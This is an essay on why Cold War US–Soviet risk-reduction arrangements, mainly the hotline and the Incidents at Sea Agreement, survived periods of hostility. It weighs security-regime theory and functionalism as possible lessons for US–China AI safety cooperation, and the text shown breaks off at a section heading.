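# Why some US–Soviet risk-reduction arrangements survived hostility: four explanations and what they predict for AI safety

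## What survived, what did not, and what "insulated" means

Between 1963 and 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of agreements to keep an accident or a misreading from starting a war between them. They set up a direct line between the two capitals, wrote rules for warships that met at sea, and promised to warn each other of missile launches. A risk-reduction arrangement is an agreement or channel that aims to prevent accidents, misreadings and unintended escalation without limiting the size of arsenals. Several kept working through years in which the two governments broke off much of their other cooperation. International relations theory offers four explanations. Which one is right affects whether the United States and China could keep a narrow arrangement on AI safety going while they quarrel about other things.

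After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter embargoed grain sales, led a boycott of the Moscow Olympics and asked the Senate to delay its vote on the SALT II arms treaty. Yet the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the hotline both stayed in use. In May 1980 an American naval delegation flew to Moscow for the agreement's yearly review, declining only the more lavish social events. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, by the naval historian Winkler (2022), describes the reviews of the next three years as cordial but frugal. Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979; in 1981 they visited the Smithsonian and a home and garden store in suburban Virginia. According to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020), Carter claimed to have sent the toughest message of his presidency over the hotline in response to the invasion.

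### The arrangements

Five of the seven arrangements in the group were still in force in January 2020, according to *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, a list from Russia Matters, a research project at Harvard.

| Arrangement | Purpose and main provisions | Operator | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (June 1963) | Quick, direct messages between the two heads of government in an emergency | On the US side, the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon | In operation since August 1963, with later upgrades to satellite, fax and email |
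| Accidents Measures Agreement (September 1971) | Safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons; immediate notice of unexplained nuclear incidents; advance notice of some missile launches | No body of its own; the hotline for urgent messages | In force in January 2020 |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement (May 1972) | No mock attacks, no interference with the other side's formations, no lights shone at a ship's bridge, a safe distance for surveillance ships; a yearly review | The two navies | In force in January 2020 |
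| Standing Consultative Commission (1972) | A private forum for questions about compliance with the 1972 arms limits | Delegations from the two governments | Ended with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 |
| Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War (June 1973) | A pledge to refrain from threats and force, and to consult urgently if nuclear conflict looms | None | In force in January 2020 |
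| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (September 1987) | An exchange of the notifications that other agreements require | The State Department in Washington; the Ministry of Defence in Moscow | Open since April 1988; in force in January 2020 |
| Ballistic-missile launch notification (May 1988) | At least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with date, launch area and impact area | The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Russia said in February 2023 that it would go on sending notifications |

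The commission fits the definition least well because it served the *Treaty Between the USA and the USSR on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, which limited weapons, and because it disappeared when the United States left that treaty. It still belongs on the list because it gave the two sides a standing forum to raise doubts about each other's conduct before those doubts became accusations.

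The arrangements differ in who runs them. Naval officers on both sides run the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) considers this one reason for its success, since career diplomats run most other agreements. The 1973 pledge has no staff, schedule or line of communication.

The arrangements also depend on one another. The 1971 accord, the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, requires both governments to make primary use of the hotline when a situation needs prompt clarification. The accord covered only launches that would leave national territory in the other side's direction, and the 1988 agreement filled that gap. Other gaps remain. For example, the naval agreement contains no rules for encounters between submarines because the United States insisted on leaving them out, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea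 Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

### The shocks

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria, armed by the Soviet Union, fought Israel, armed by the United States. When the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned that he might send troops unilaterally to enforce a ceasefire, the United States raised the alert level of its forces around the world, including its nuclear forces. The two countries had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement seventeen months earlier and the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War four months earlier.

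The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended what remained of détente, the easing of tension that had produced most of the agreements of the early 1970s. It also put the naval talks at risk, because Pentagon officials considered postponing the May 1980 review or moving it to a neutral city.

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 (KAL 007), a civilian airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. American ships searched for the wreckage, and Soviet attempts to interfere with the salvage stopped after a warning to "cut it out", Winkler reports in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, a veteran of many reviews, told him that at the next one, in May 1984, the Soviet officers did everything they could to preserve the agreement. The hotline also survived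 this period and was improved. Talks on adding a fax link opened in Moscow in August 1983, weeks before the shootdown, resumed in January and April 1984, and finished in July, according to the U.S. Department of State's history of the 1984 hotline agreement.

On 24 March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany killed Major Arthur Nicholson, a US Army officer. He belonged to a military liaison mission that watched Soviet forces there under a 1947 US–Soviet agreement, as *How a Major on 'Cutting Edge' of Cold War Was Killed on Routine Mission* explains. The Soviet Union took three years to apologise and still refused to compensate his family, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apologize for Killing U.S. Officer in 1985*.

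The naval reviews were one of very few places where serving US and Soviet officers still sat down together. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the delegations kept meeting in years when the two sides had suspended all other military contacts. "All" is an overstatement, because Nicholson's own mission was still driving around East Germany in March 1985, thirty-eight years after the agreement that created it.

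Scientific and cultural exchanges fared worse than the hotline and the naval talks. They are the natural group for comparison, because any explanation of why the hotline and the talks lasted must also explain why the exchange agreements did not. Since 1958, successive versions of the general exchange agreement had sent scholars, orchestras and exhibitions in both directions. The agreement expired at the end of 1979, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington did not renew it until the Geneva summit of November 1985. In December 1981, when Poland's government imposed martial law, President Ronald Reagan announced that he would also let the agreements on energy and on science and technology lapse.

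### Four levels of insulation

An arrangement is insulated when both governments go on using and observing it while their relations in other areas worsen. An observer can check this at four levels:

- the text stays in force, and neither side withdraws or declares it void;
- the two sides hold the meetings that the agreement calls for, on or near the due date;
- officials use the channel when an occasion for it arises;
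- commanders, crews and governments obey the rules.

Few arrangements can be judged on all four. The hotline has almost no rules to break. In the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the 1963 hotline memorandum, each government agrees to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The 1973 pledge has only a text and some very general rules. Of the arrangements that met the shocks of 1973 to 1985, only the Incidents at Sea Agreement had a text, yearly meetings, a working channel through the naval attachés and detailed rules of conduct. This is one reason so much of the evidence comes from it, but that evidence needs some care because a single agreement between two navies may not be typical.

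The agreement's text remained in force throughout 1985, and a State Department spokesman said that both sides still thought the talks important, but the meeting due in Washington that spring did not take place. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea*, a wire report from the time, the Soviets cancelled after the Pentagon announced that it would curtail or drop the social side of the visit because of the Nicholson killing. It was the first time the two navies had missed the annual meeting. The Los Angeles Times' *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*, an editorial, blamed Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who had imposed the change over the Navy's protests and without consulting the Secretary of State. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, Weinberger postponed the review from May to November. The accounts disagree about who called the meeting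 off, but they agree that the killing of an army officer on land disrupted a meeting about safety at sea.

The shooting further complicates any simple account of insulation because, for half a year, the supposedly sheltered technical arrangement suffered while the most political negotiation, the arms control talks in Geneva, did not. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that American officers stayed away from a ceremony for the fortieth anniversary of the meeting of the two armies on the Elbe, but that the Geneva talks continued undisturbed and Reagan said the shooting made him keener on a summit.

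In April 1980, by contrast, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeated violations, but the two delegations still met on schedule in May.

Obedience is the hardest level to measure. Bogart, reviewing Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, notes that the book lists some 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972, and over 300 reportable incidents in the decades since. The higher later count is weak evidence that the rules changed little, because it covers a longer period and includes Chinese ships and aircraft. The agreement's yearly complaints session also gives both navies a reason to write down incidents that nobody would have recorded before. The counts do show that obedience was never complete, even while the agreement was in force.

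### Durability, effectiveness and neglect

An arrangement is durable if it survives over time, whatever the cause, and insulated if it survives despite hostility elsewhere in the relationship. A durable arrangement may never have been tested by such hostility. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened in April 1988, when relations were warming fast. Neither they nor the launch notification agreement of the same year went through any of the four shocks, so their survival to the end of the Cold War is not evidence that they were insulated.

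The centres faced a harder test after the Ukraine crisis of 2014. The two governments suspended a working group on arms control and another on cyber security, according to Russia Matters, while the centres' agreement remained in force. The cyber group had arranged to send its own messages over the centres' links, so the links lost a user but stayed in place. Hostility is not the only reason such bodies end. The Standing Consultative Commission lasted through the worst years of the early 1980s and ended in 2002, when Washington and Moscow were on unusually good terms.

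Effectiveness, meaning whether an arrangement makes war or accident less likely, is another separate matter. The hotline is the clearest case of an arrangement that was well insulated but whose effect is doubtful. It has worked without interruption since 1963, but according to *Was There Really a Red Telephone Hotline During the Cold War*, there is no evidence that anyone ever averted a nuclear disaster with it. Miller goes further and shows it doing harm. The two leaders left it idle through the weeks of mounting tension before the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, then exchanged twenty messages over it during the war. On 10 June the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action and warn of a "grave catastrophe", and President Lyndon Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. Other messages in the exchange were reassuring, and the crisis passed. In Miller's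 account, the line carries whatever the leaders want to send.

There is better evidence that the naval agreement worked. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, credit it with reducing the number and severity of confrontations. At a 1983 news conference quoted by Winkler, Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting and it stopped. He said the Americans in turn changed how their pilots joined up on Soviet bombers. Lehman was defending his own service's agreement, but he was a hawk in a hawkish administration and had no obvious reason to flatter the Soviet Navy.

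An arrangement that survived through neglect can look insulated. The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War has unlimited duration and requires no upkeep, so it may have survived only because nobody has had a reason to end it. Two kinds of evidence help to rule out neglect. One is that officials considered postponing a meeting but decided to hold it on time, as the Pentagon did with the naval review in 1980. The other is that the governments spent money and negotiating time on the arrangement while relations were bad, as they did when they agreed to add fax machines to the hotline ten months after the KAL 007 shootdown. Periods when the hotline went unused are not evidence either way, because its designers intended it for emergencies.

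The need for these arrangements only partly explains why they survived. People who design an arrangement for bad times should expect it to last through them, and a reviewer of Winkler's book for Air University makes the related point that navies cooperate because of political tension as well as in spite of it. But the need for an arrangement does not by itself protect it from a president or a defence secretary who is looking for something to cancel, and it did not in 1985.

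Under each of the four explanations, something different protects an arrangement from hostility. According to security-regime theory, rivals keep to shared rules because each expects the other to do the same and both would be worse off if the rules collapsed. Functionalists hold that governments can separate cooperation on technical tasks from politics, and that such cooperation tends to spread from one task to the next. In the bureaucratic politics view, the agency that runs an arrangement (its "owner agency") has a stake in keeping it and defends it against the rest of the government. Under tit-for-tat reciprocity, each side answers the other's last move in kind and on the same issue, so a navy that keeps the rules at sea is treated the same way in return, whatever its government has done on land.

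## Security-regime theory: rules that outlast the mood that produced them

Security-regime theorists look to the rules themselves to explain insulation. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner 1982) gives the standard definition of a regime as a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, explicit or implicit, on which states' expectations converge in one area of their relations. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct. Norms are standards of behaviour, defined as rights and obligations. Rules are specific requirements or prohibitions, and procedures are the usual ways of making and carrying out joint decisions.

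The Incidents at Sea Agreement has all four elements. It rests on the belief that a collision between warships could start a fight neither government wants. Its norm is that each navy may use the high seas but must not endanger the other's ships. The ban on mock attacks is a rule, and the yearly review is a procedure. The 1973 pledge on preventing nuclear war has many norms but almost no specific rules.

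Krasner counts a change in rules or procedures as a change within the regime if the norms stay the same. If governments abandon the principles or norms, the regime ends or a different one replaces it. A regime weakens when governments follow it less consistently. His example is the protection of diplomats. Spies who pose as diplomats and governments that bug embassies weaken the regime, but they act in secret and so do not challenge the norm. Iran's government did challenge the norm when it backed the seizure of American diplomats. By this standard, the missed naval review of 1985 was a lapse in procedure, since neither government disputed that warships should keep clear of each other.

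### Jervis's stricter test

Krasner's definition of a regime could cover much ordinary prudence. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote about security for the same issue of the journal, used a narrower definition. As Krasner reports his view, a regime is a form of cooperation that goes beyond following short-run self-interest. Jervis therefore excluded the restraints that both sides observed in the Korean War, such as not bombing certain sanctuaries, because they rested on short-term calculations and behaviour changed when power and interests changed.

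Robert Jervis counts Morton Kaplan's version of the balance of power as a security regime, but not Kenneth Waltz's, because only in Kaplan's do states restrain themselves. In Waltz's account, states stop one another from growing too strong because each fears the rest, and no state has to hold itself back. In Kaplan's, states accept limits on their own conduct, for instance by sparing a defeated great power because the system needs it.

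This test is hard for a risk-reduction arrangement to pass. A captain who keeps his distance from a Soviet destroyer may be obeying the 1972 agreement, but he also does not want to be rammed. Compliance is evidence of a rule's influence only in cases where breaking the rule would have brought some advantage.

Jervis thought regimes were harder to establish in security than in trade, for several reasons. Security is more competitive, since the forces that protect one state often threaten its neighbour. Mistakes are also more dangerous, because a government cheated in trade loses money and can retaliate, but one that misjudges an attack may be unable to recover. States also struggle to judge how much security they have or need. And because the same weapons and movements can serve attack or defence, a government cannot easily infer a rival's intentions from its behaviour.

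Jervis added a qualification that is important for accident prevention. He suggested that the deciding factor is the degree of conflict of interest, whatever the subject. Some security issues involve less conflict than some economic ones, and he thought those cases might be worth studying. He did not pursue them himself, because people who study security tend to focus on the sharpest conflicts.

### The conditions, and the Concert of Europe

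Jervis named four conditions for a security regime to form:

- the great powers prefer a regulated environment to one in which every state acts alone;
- each believes that the others also value mutual security and cooperation;
- no major power believes that it can best make itself secure by expanding;
- all of them see both war and the individual pursuit of security as costly.

Jervis's clear example of a security regime was the Concert of Europe, the system of consultation and restraint that the great powers set up after they defeated Napoleon in 1815. They had just fought a generation of wars and knew how much harm war did. France, the one power that had sought safety and glory in expansion, had lost. Each government could see that the others were tired of war too. The powers sharply moderated their competition and gave up some advantages because they expected the others to do the same.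 In Jervis's view, they were still pursuing their own interests, but they defined those interests more broadly and over a longer term than usual.

The theory relies heavily on this one example, which is a weakness. Humphreys, in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, points out that Jervis took his definition of a concert directly from the nineteenth-century case, including the claim that concerts arise only after a major war against a would-be dominant power. That seems to rule out building one to avoid such a war. Historians and political scientists also dispute the case itself. Lindley describes how Matthew Rendall and Korina Kagan re-examined the great powers' diplomacy over the Greek revolt of the 1820s and found a good deal of power politics, though Rendall accepts that the powers were content with the status quo. If even the Concert's members acted largely out of calculation,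 then perhaps no states have passed Jervis's test, and failing it is weaker evidence about the superpowers than it first appears.

Jervis concluded in 1982 that US–Soviet relations were not a security regime, because their rules had little influence of their own and directly reflected the two states' power and interests. The superpowers' relationship as a whole meets his conditions for a regime poorly, but encounters between their warships at sea meet them much better.

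| Condition | The US–Soviet relationship as a whole | Warships meeting at sea |
|---|---|---|
| A preference for regulation | Partial: both feared nuclear war, but each wanted freedom to arm and to support its clients | Yes for surface ships and aircraft; Washington kept submarines out |
| Belief that the other side shares the aim | Weak, and weaker still after Afghanistan | Fairly strong: each navy saw the other change its practice after complaints |
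| No search for security through expansion | Doubtful: Moscow held Eastern Europe as a buffer and invaded Afghanistan | Hardly relevant: a near-collision wins no territory |
| War and going it alone both look costly | War did; building up forces alone often looked affordable | Yes: collisions damage ships, and harassment invites harassment |

Jervis argued that fear of nuclear war was not enough to meet the last condition. One side can avoid an all-out war by giving way, so a government that knows its rival is frightened can press harder. Both governments used the shared danger this way in October 1973, Brezhnev with his warning and Washington with its nuclear alert.

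Game theorists call this kind of situation "chicken", after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Arthur Stein, another contributor to Krasner's issue, was more hopeful, arguing that a rule about who gives way has an effect of its own when acting separately could bring disaster on both sides. The two views are compatible once the subject is specific enough. No rule settled who should give way in the Middle East, but the naval agreement specified how ships should behave when they met.

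### Nye's partial regimes

Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, agreed that no overall regime governed the security relationship, but he found that parts of it had regimes whose rules constrained both governments. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, called the result "an incomplete mosaic of partial security regimes". Adler wrote that in some cases these regimes had made reciprocity routine, limited competition, passed on the information that compliance requires, and created an expectation that governments should not break off diplomacy and negotiations in a crisis.

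That expectation is a norm of insulation, and its record is mixed. In late 1983 the Soviet Union walked out of the Geneva talks on intermediate-range missiles as new American missiles arrived in Europe, and it let the strategic arms talks lapse a few weeks later. The hotline talks survived that winter. The missile talks failed because of a dispute over the missiles, not because hostility spread from another issue. Still, their collapse shows that a partial regime does little to protect negotiations on the subject of the quarrel.

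Nye argues that the partial regimes arose through learning, by which he means that experience or new information changes what policymakers believe. They may change only their means, which is simple learning, or reconsider their goals, which is complex learning. Learning can produce a regime, which can then prompt more learning by giving the two sides regular occasions to exchange information. Networks of experts can carry ideas from one government to the other.

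Nye found different degrees of learning in five areas of the nuclear relationship, and their histories differ a good deal.

Leaders on both sides gradually came to believe that nuclear weapons were too destructive for anyone to win a nuclear war. Nye cites a 1965 exchange in which the Soviet general Talenskii called it a dangerous illusion to think that thermonuclear war could still serve politics, while a Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin warned that ruling out victory led to fatalism. In 1985 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. This learning concerned goals and produced few specific rules.

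**Control problems** are the dangers of accidental or unauthorised use and of losing control in a crisis. Most risk-reduction arrangements address these problems, and it is unusually easy to see how experience led to the rules. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, important messages took hours to arrive, and the two governments agreed on the hotline eight months later. The United States also developed electronic locks for its nuclear weapons, and American officials spoke openly about them, hoping Moscow would adopt something similar.

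The Soviet Union helped China work towards a nuclear bomb in the 1950s, then regretted it and cut off the aid. By 1968 it had joined the United States in sponsoring the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both governments had learned from dealing with their own allies that they shared an interest in keeping the number of nuclear states small.

Some American experts argued that missile defences would undermine arms race stability by driving both sides to build more missiles. Adler traces how this idea reached the US government, spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Washington's agreement with the principle did not last. Reagan announced a large missile defence programme in 1983, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

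**Deterrent force structure** covers which weapons to build and where to base them. Each side certainly learned from the other, but often by imitation, which creates no shared rule. Nye reports that after the US Air Force saw the Soviets keep trains carrying a new missile in garrison, it decided that doing the same might be safe enough.

The most durable rules were in areas where the two governments' interests conflicted least, so interests alone might explain the pattern, with learning adding nothing. Timing helps somewhat in separating the two explanations. Both navies had an interest in avoiding collisions throughout the 1960s, yet they had no agreement until 1972. Their ships collided in the Sea of Japan in 1967, and Washington proposed talks in 1968, which fits the idea that people were learning from experience. But Moscow took more than two years to accept, and by then relations were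 improving, so détente explains the date of the agreement about as well.

### Why a regime is easier to keep than to build

Learning may explain why governments adopt a rule, but not why they keep it after relations sour. To explain that, the theory draws on Robert Keohane, who worked mainly on economic cooperation. His *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982) explains the number and strength of regimes by the rational choices of the states that use them. Governments want regimes because some mutually beneficial agreements are hard to reach without them, and harder to trust. His *After Hegemony* then distinguishes creating regimes from maintaining them. The United States had built many of the post-war economic regimes when it dominated the world economy, and Keohane argued that they would not necessarily decay as its dominance declined. The equivalent claim for the Cold War is that the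 rules of détente could remain in force after détente ended.

Keohane's mechanism has three parts. A regime gives each government information about the other's conduct, so it need not assume the worst. At the naval reviews, for example, officers went through the year's incidents and heard each other's explanations. A regime also makes bargaining easier, because the parties already have a text, a forum and people who know one another. When the two governments agreed in 1988 to give notice of missile launches, they could send the notices through risk reduction centres that had just opened. Finally, a regime puts each government's reputation at stake, because others may be slower to accept a new promise from a government that has abandoned an earlier one.

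Two inequalities show why this makes an arrangement easier to keep than to build. Let B be the benefit of an arrangement to one government, N the one-time burden of negotiating it, M the burden of running it, and R the damage to that government's reputation if it leaves. The government will build the arrangement only if B is greater than N + M. Once the arrangement exists, N no longer matters, and the government will keep it as long as B + R is greater than M. If B is between M − R and M + N, the government would not build the arrangement today but will keep one that already exists. On this theory, insulated arrangements are those for which B is in that range when relations turn bad.

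M includes the political damage from being seen to cooperate with an enemy. American officers limited that damage in 1980 by skipping the lavish parties, but by one account doing the same in 1985 backfired. R is the least dependable of the four quantities because governments have several reputations. In the spring of 1985, Weinberger seems to have cared more about looking firm after an officer's death than about looking reliable to the Soviet Navy.

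Rittberger and Zürn (1989), in *Towards Regulated Anarchy in East-West Relations*, make the same distinction for the Cold War. They presume that, other things being equal, more intense conflict makes a regime less likely to form but has no direct effect on whether it survives. Drawing on John Lewis Gaddis and Harald Müller, they also describe a pattern in which East–West cooperation rose after the Second World War, in the mid-1950s and after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In this pattern, each downturn damaged cooperative security arrangements without dismantling all of them, and upturns usually carried cooperation above its previous peak.

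The pattern is encouraging, but it is limited evidence. The total can rise even when many individual agreements fail. Rittberger and Zürn expected all of their first five case studies to be regimes, and four were. A sample chosen that way can show what successful regimes have in common, but not how many similar arrangements failed.

Their definitions distinguish "regulated" conflict management, in which both sides give up certain unilateral options, from "controlled" conflict management, in which the parties have weak rules and a forum for communication but keep almost all their freedom of action. The hotline looks like the controlled kind, since it restricts neither leader's policy. If so, the most durable of the arrangements was not a regime, and the theory can explain its survival only to the extent that the hotline belongs to a wider set of rules. The 1971 accord, which relies on the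 hotline for urgent messages, is some evidence that it does.

Müller's 1993 work added a domestic side to the argument by describing how governments internalise the principles, norms and rules of security regimes. Once a rule is part of laws, orders and ministry routine, changing it requires winning an argument at home. People who had no part in making the agreement can invoke it against their own government. Rittberger and Zürn treat this internalisation as part of what defines a regime, in which members take the required behaviour for granted.

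The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is an example of an internalised rule. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty that would have allowed much broader testing of missile defences. Senators who had studied the negotiating record objected, and Congress used its control over funding to hold the tests to the traditional reading, so the Soviet Union did not have to enforce it. Internalising the rule did not make it permanent, because a later president could still withdraw from the treaty with six months' notice.

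Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996), in *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, define a regime's robustness, or resilience, as its staying power in the face of external challenges. Insulation is robustness against one such challenge. An observer can judge a regime's effectiveness at any time, but can judge its robustness only after its circumstances have changed.

The whole argument then runs as follows:

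1. Both governments would lose from an accident that neither intends, and rules that both follow make one less likely.
2. Neither government can rely on the rules unless it expects the other to follow them.
3. Repeated compliance, together with a procedure for discussing breaches, creates that expectation and sustains it.
4. Starting such an arrangement costs more than keeping it, and leaving has costs of its own.
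5. Hostility over other issues changes neither the danger of accidents nor the record of compliance.
6. Therefore hostility that would have stopped two governments from making the arrangement will not, within limits, make them give it up.

The fifth premise is the easiest to attack. A government that sees its rival invade a neighbour may well decide that it can't trust any of the rival's promises. Carter's retreat from SALT II looks like such a decision. Even so, the two governments largely kept to the unratified treaty's limits until 1986. Reagan had denounced the treaty during his campaign, but he chose not to undercut it for most of his first six years in office. Expectations about a particular rule can evidently survive a general collapse of trust, at least for a few years.

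### Whether the rules do any work

Realists deny that the rules matter much. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) argues that institutions, a term he uses interchangeably with regimes, basically reflect the distribution of power. Great powers create them out of self-interest, and they have no independent effect on what states do. He accepts that states often cooperate, but argues that competition for security limits how far they can, because no central authority stands above them, they can never be sure of one another's intentions, and all of them can do one another harm. Susan Strange had made a similar objection in Krasner's issue, arguing that the arrangements scholars dignify with the name of regime are easily upset when bargaining power or perceptions of national interest change.

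Realists argue that the hotline survived because both governments wanted it in 1963 and have wanted it ever since. Scientific and cultural exchanges lapsed, on this view, because Washington no longer wanted them enough. This explanation is simpler than regime theory, and it covers the exchanges as well as the arrangements that lasted.

Keohane and Lisa Martin, replying to Mearsheimer in 1995, agreed that institutions grow out of interests and power but argued that they still affect what governments do. Governments would hardly spend years negotiating institutions that made no difference. The argument does not depend on altruism, because an institution can change what a purely self-interested government does by changing what that government knows. Mearsheimer recognises that this school, liberal institutionalism, accepts that states act from self-interest.

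The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow and concerns whether two governments with the same interests would have behaved the same way without the rule. The two navies offer a rough comparison. They had as much reason to avoid collisions in 1971 as in 1973, but they had agreed signals, rules and a yearly review meeting only in 1973. Redden and Saunders judge that confrontations became fewer and less severe. Détente began at about the same time and could explain the early improvement. It cannot explain why, in Lehman's account, the reviews were still stopping particular kinds of harassment in 1983, more than three years after détente ended. His account is the best available evidence for the information mechanism, though it comes from one side.

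The survival of the 1980 review is weaker evidence for regime theory than it looks. Regime theorists see a rule that held against political pressure, but realists can say that higher tension made collisions more dangerous and so increased both navies' interest in talking. A case can distinguish the two theories only if a government's interest in an arrangement falls and the arrangement lasts anyway. The fight over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty comes close, because the administration wanted to do something that the accepted reading forbade and for some years could not do it. Realists might fairly answer that Congress judged the national interest differently, but they would then be giving up the idea that a single national interest determines policy without help from rules or domestic procedures.

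### The problem of circularity

Another objection concerns how scholars identify regimes. If a scholar infers a regime from two navies' restraint and then uses the regime to explain that restraint, the explanation is circular. Haggard and Simmons's *Theories of International Regimes* (1987) raised this criticism, and Keohane later made it too, as Hasenclever and colleagues record. Scholars have used behavioural, cognitive and formal criteria to identify regimes, and these can give different answers about the same event.

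The behavioural method looks at whether states comply. Mark Zacher allows for some deviation but becomes suspicious if states break the rules on the few occasions when they would benefit from it. The naval agreement did poorly by that test in the autumn of 1983. Soviet ships interfered with the American search for the wreck of KAL 007, which was valuable because it might contain evidence about what had happened to the airliner.

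Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie, who proposed the cognitive method, thought the number of violations mattered less than how the parties treated them, whether with reproaches, excuses or justifications. People make excuses only when they recognise a rule. By this standard, the same episode looks better for the agreement, because the Soviets heeded the American warning to stop. Keohane objected that nobody can measure how far understandings are shared. Hasenclever and colleagues answer that researchers can study what the parties say to each other without reading minds.

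Keohane preferred the formal method, which counts a regime as present when governments have agreed on explicit rules. Scholars can then identify the regime from a treaty and look separately for its effects, instead of inferring it from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. This is usually the safest method for risk-reduction arrangements, because nearly all of them have a text. However, it would include the 1973 pledge, which was followed by very little practice, and miss the years when both governments observed SALT II even though the treaty was never in force.

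Circular reasoning is a more serious problem when explaining durability than when explaining behaviour. Saying that the naval agreement lasted because it was robust explains nothing if its lasting is the only evidence of robustness. To avoid this, an analyst has to identify the supposed sources of durability beforehand: specific rules, a working procedure for complaints, a record of compliance and integration into domestic routine. The Incidents at Sea Agreement had all of these by 1979, before the invasion of Afghanistan tested it.

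### What the theory predicts

If the theory is right, the arrangements that last should have specific rules on a matter where the rivals' interests conflict little, and a regular way for each side to check on the other and complain. Older agreements should also be more durable, because several years of meetings leave a record that each side can consult, while an agreement signed a few months before a crisis has only the good mood of its signing to support it. The naval agreement should therefore have been more fragile in October 1973 than in May 1980. A pledge without procedures may remain formally in effect for decades, but it should have little influence on anyone's behaviour.

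The theory also implies that if two governments wait for a crisis to show them the need for new rules, the crisis may make agreement impossible. The hotline is a partial exception, since it followed a crisis within months, but relations had begun to improve by then.

Invasions, boycotts and insults over other issues should not break a regime. A government could break it by openly rejecting the norm, for instance by claiming a right to threaten the other side's ships. Repeated unexplained violations would break it more slowly, as would the loss of the meetings where the parties hear explanations. A large enough change in interests could also break it, despite the advantage that existing arrangements have over new ones. If one navy came to see the risk of collision as a useful way to keep the other out of an area, it would no longer hold the belief on which the agreement depends, and the rules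 would probably collapse.

Security-regime theory also implies that the naval agreement should have been more sensitive to conduct at sea than to events on land. The two most relevant episodes suggest the opposite. The 1980 review went ahead despite American complaints about Soviet conduct at sea, while a killing on land disrupted the 1985 review.

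## Functionalism: technical work kept apart from politics

Functionalists look first at the naval officers' work, then at the rules they had signed. They argue that the technical nature of the work protects the arrangement. Officers who compare notes on signals and safe distances face a practical problem that is much the same for both navies, whatever their governments think of each other. The argument goes back to David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political scientist in London, and his short book *A Working Peace System* (1943).

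### Mitrany's argument

By the late 1930s the League of Nations had failed to handle international crises, and many internationalists wanted a federation or a world state to take over some of the powers of national governments. Mitrany objected that a federation needs a constitution, so governments have to settle who holds power over whom before they do anything useful together. He also objected that it draws a new border between members and outsiders. He wanted governments to start with jobs that people in several countries needed done, and to create a separate body for each job.

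The task would then determine the body's membership, reach and powers. Railways need coordination across a continent, shipping across oceans and aviation across the whole world, so the organisation for each would cover a different area. A country with no interest in one task could stay out of that body and still join others. Governments would hand over only the authority each task required, without first having to settle an argument about sovereignty.

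Mitrany had seen something like this in the United States, where he spent much of the 1930s. *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (Rosenboim 2013) recounts that he became an expert on the Tennessee Valley Authority and considered it an inspiring success. Congress had created the authority in 1933 to build dams, control floods and generate power. It worked across state lines because the river basin crosses seven states, and no state had to give up its government. Mitrany also admired how large companies operated across borders, and from 1943 he advised the multinational Unilever on international politics. Rosenboim notes that Mitrany's book outlined the new system broadly, with few practical details.

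The outline depends on Mitrany's assumption that the specialists in each agency would agree on what to do, because the task itself would determine the answer. He called this "technical self-determination". According to *International functionalism and democracy*, several critics find the idea naive and undemocratic because it leaves no room for disagreement about policy. The article answers that this way of making decisions is Mitrany's own addition and that functionalism can do without it. Dropping it may save the theory as a plan for world government, but it weakens the theory as an explanation of how technical work stays insulated from politics. If specialists can disagree about policy just as politicians do, the technical character of their work no longer keeps quarrels out.

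Mitrany was mostly thinking of welfare services such as transport, health, power and food. An agreement to stop warships from colliding provides no such service, so applying his theory to it extends the theory. The extension is reasonable because both navies had a specific need that shaped the agreement. They wanted signals, distances and yearly talks between people who handle ships, and they created no permanent organisation because the task did not require one.

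The word "functional" has a different meaning in regime theory. Haggard and Simmons use it for Keohane's kind of explanation, which they list as one of four approaches to regimes, alongside structural, game-theoretic and cognitive ones. An institution can supply information and ease bargaining whether it limits nuclear missiles or delivers letters, so Keohane's theory gives no reason to think technical subjects are specially protected. Haggard and Simmons trace his ideas to economists such as Douglass North and Oliver Williamson, while the neo-functionalists, who revised Mitrany's theory in the 1950s and 1960s, drew on organisation scholars such as James D. Thompson.

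### Insulation and spread

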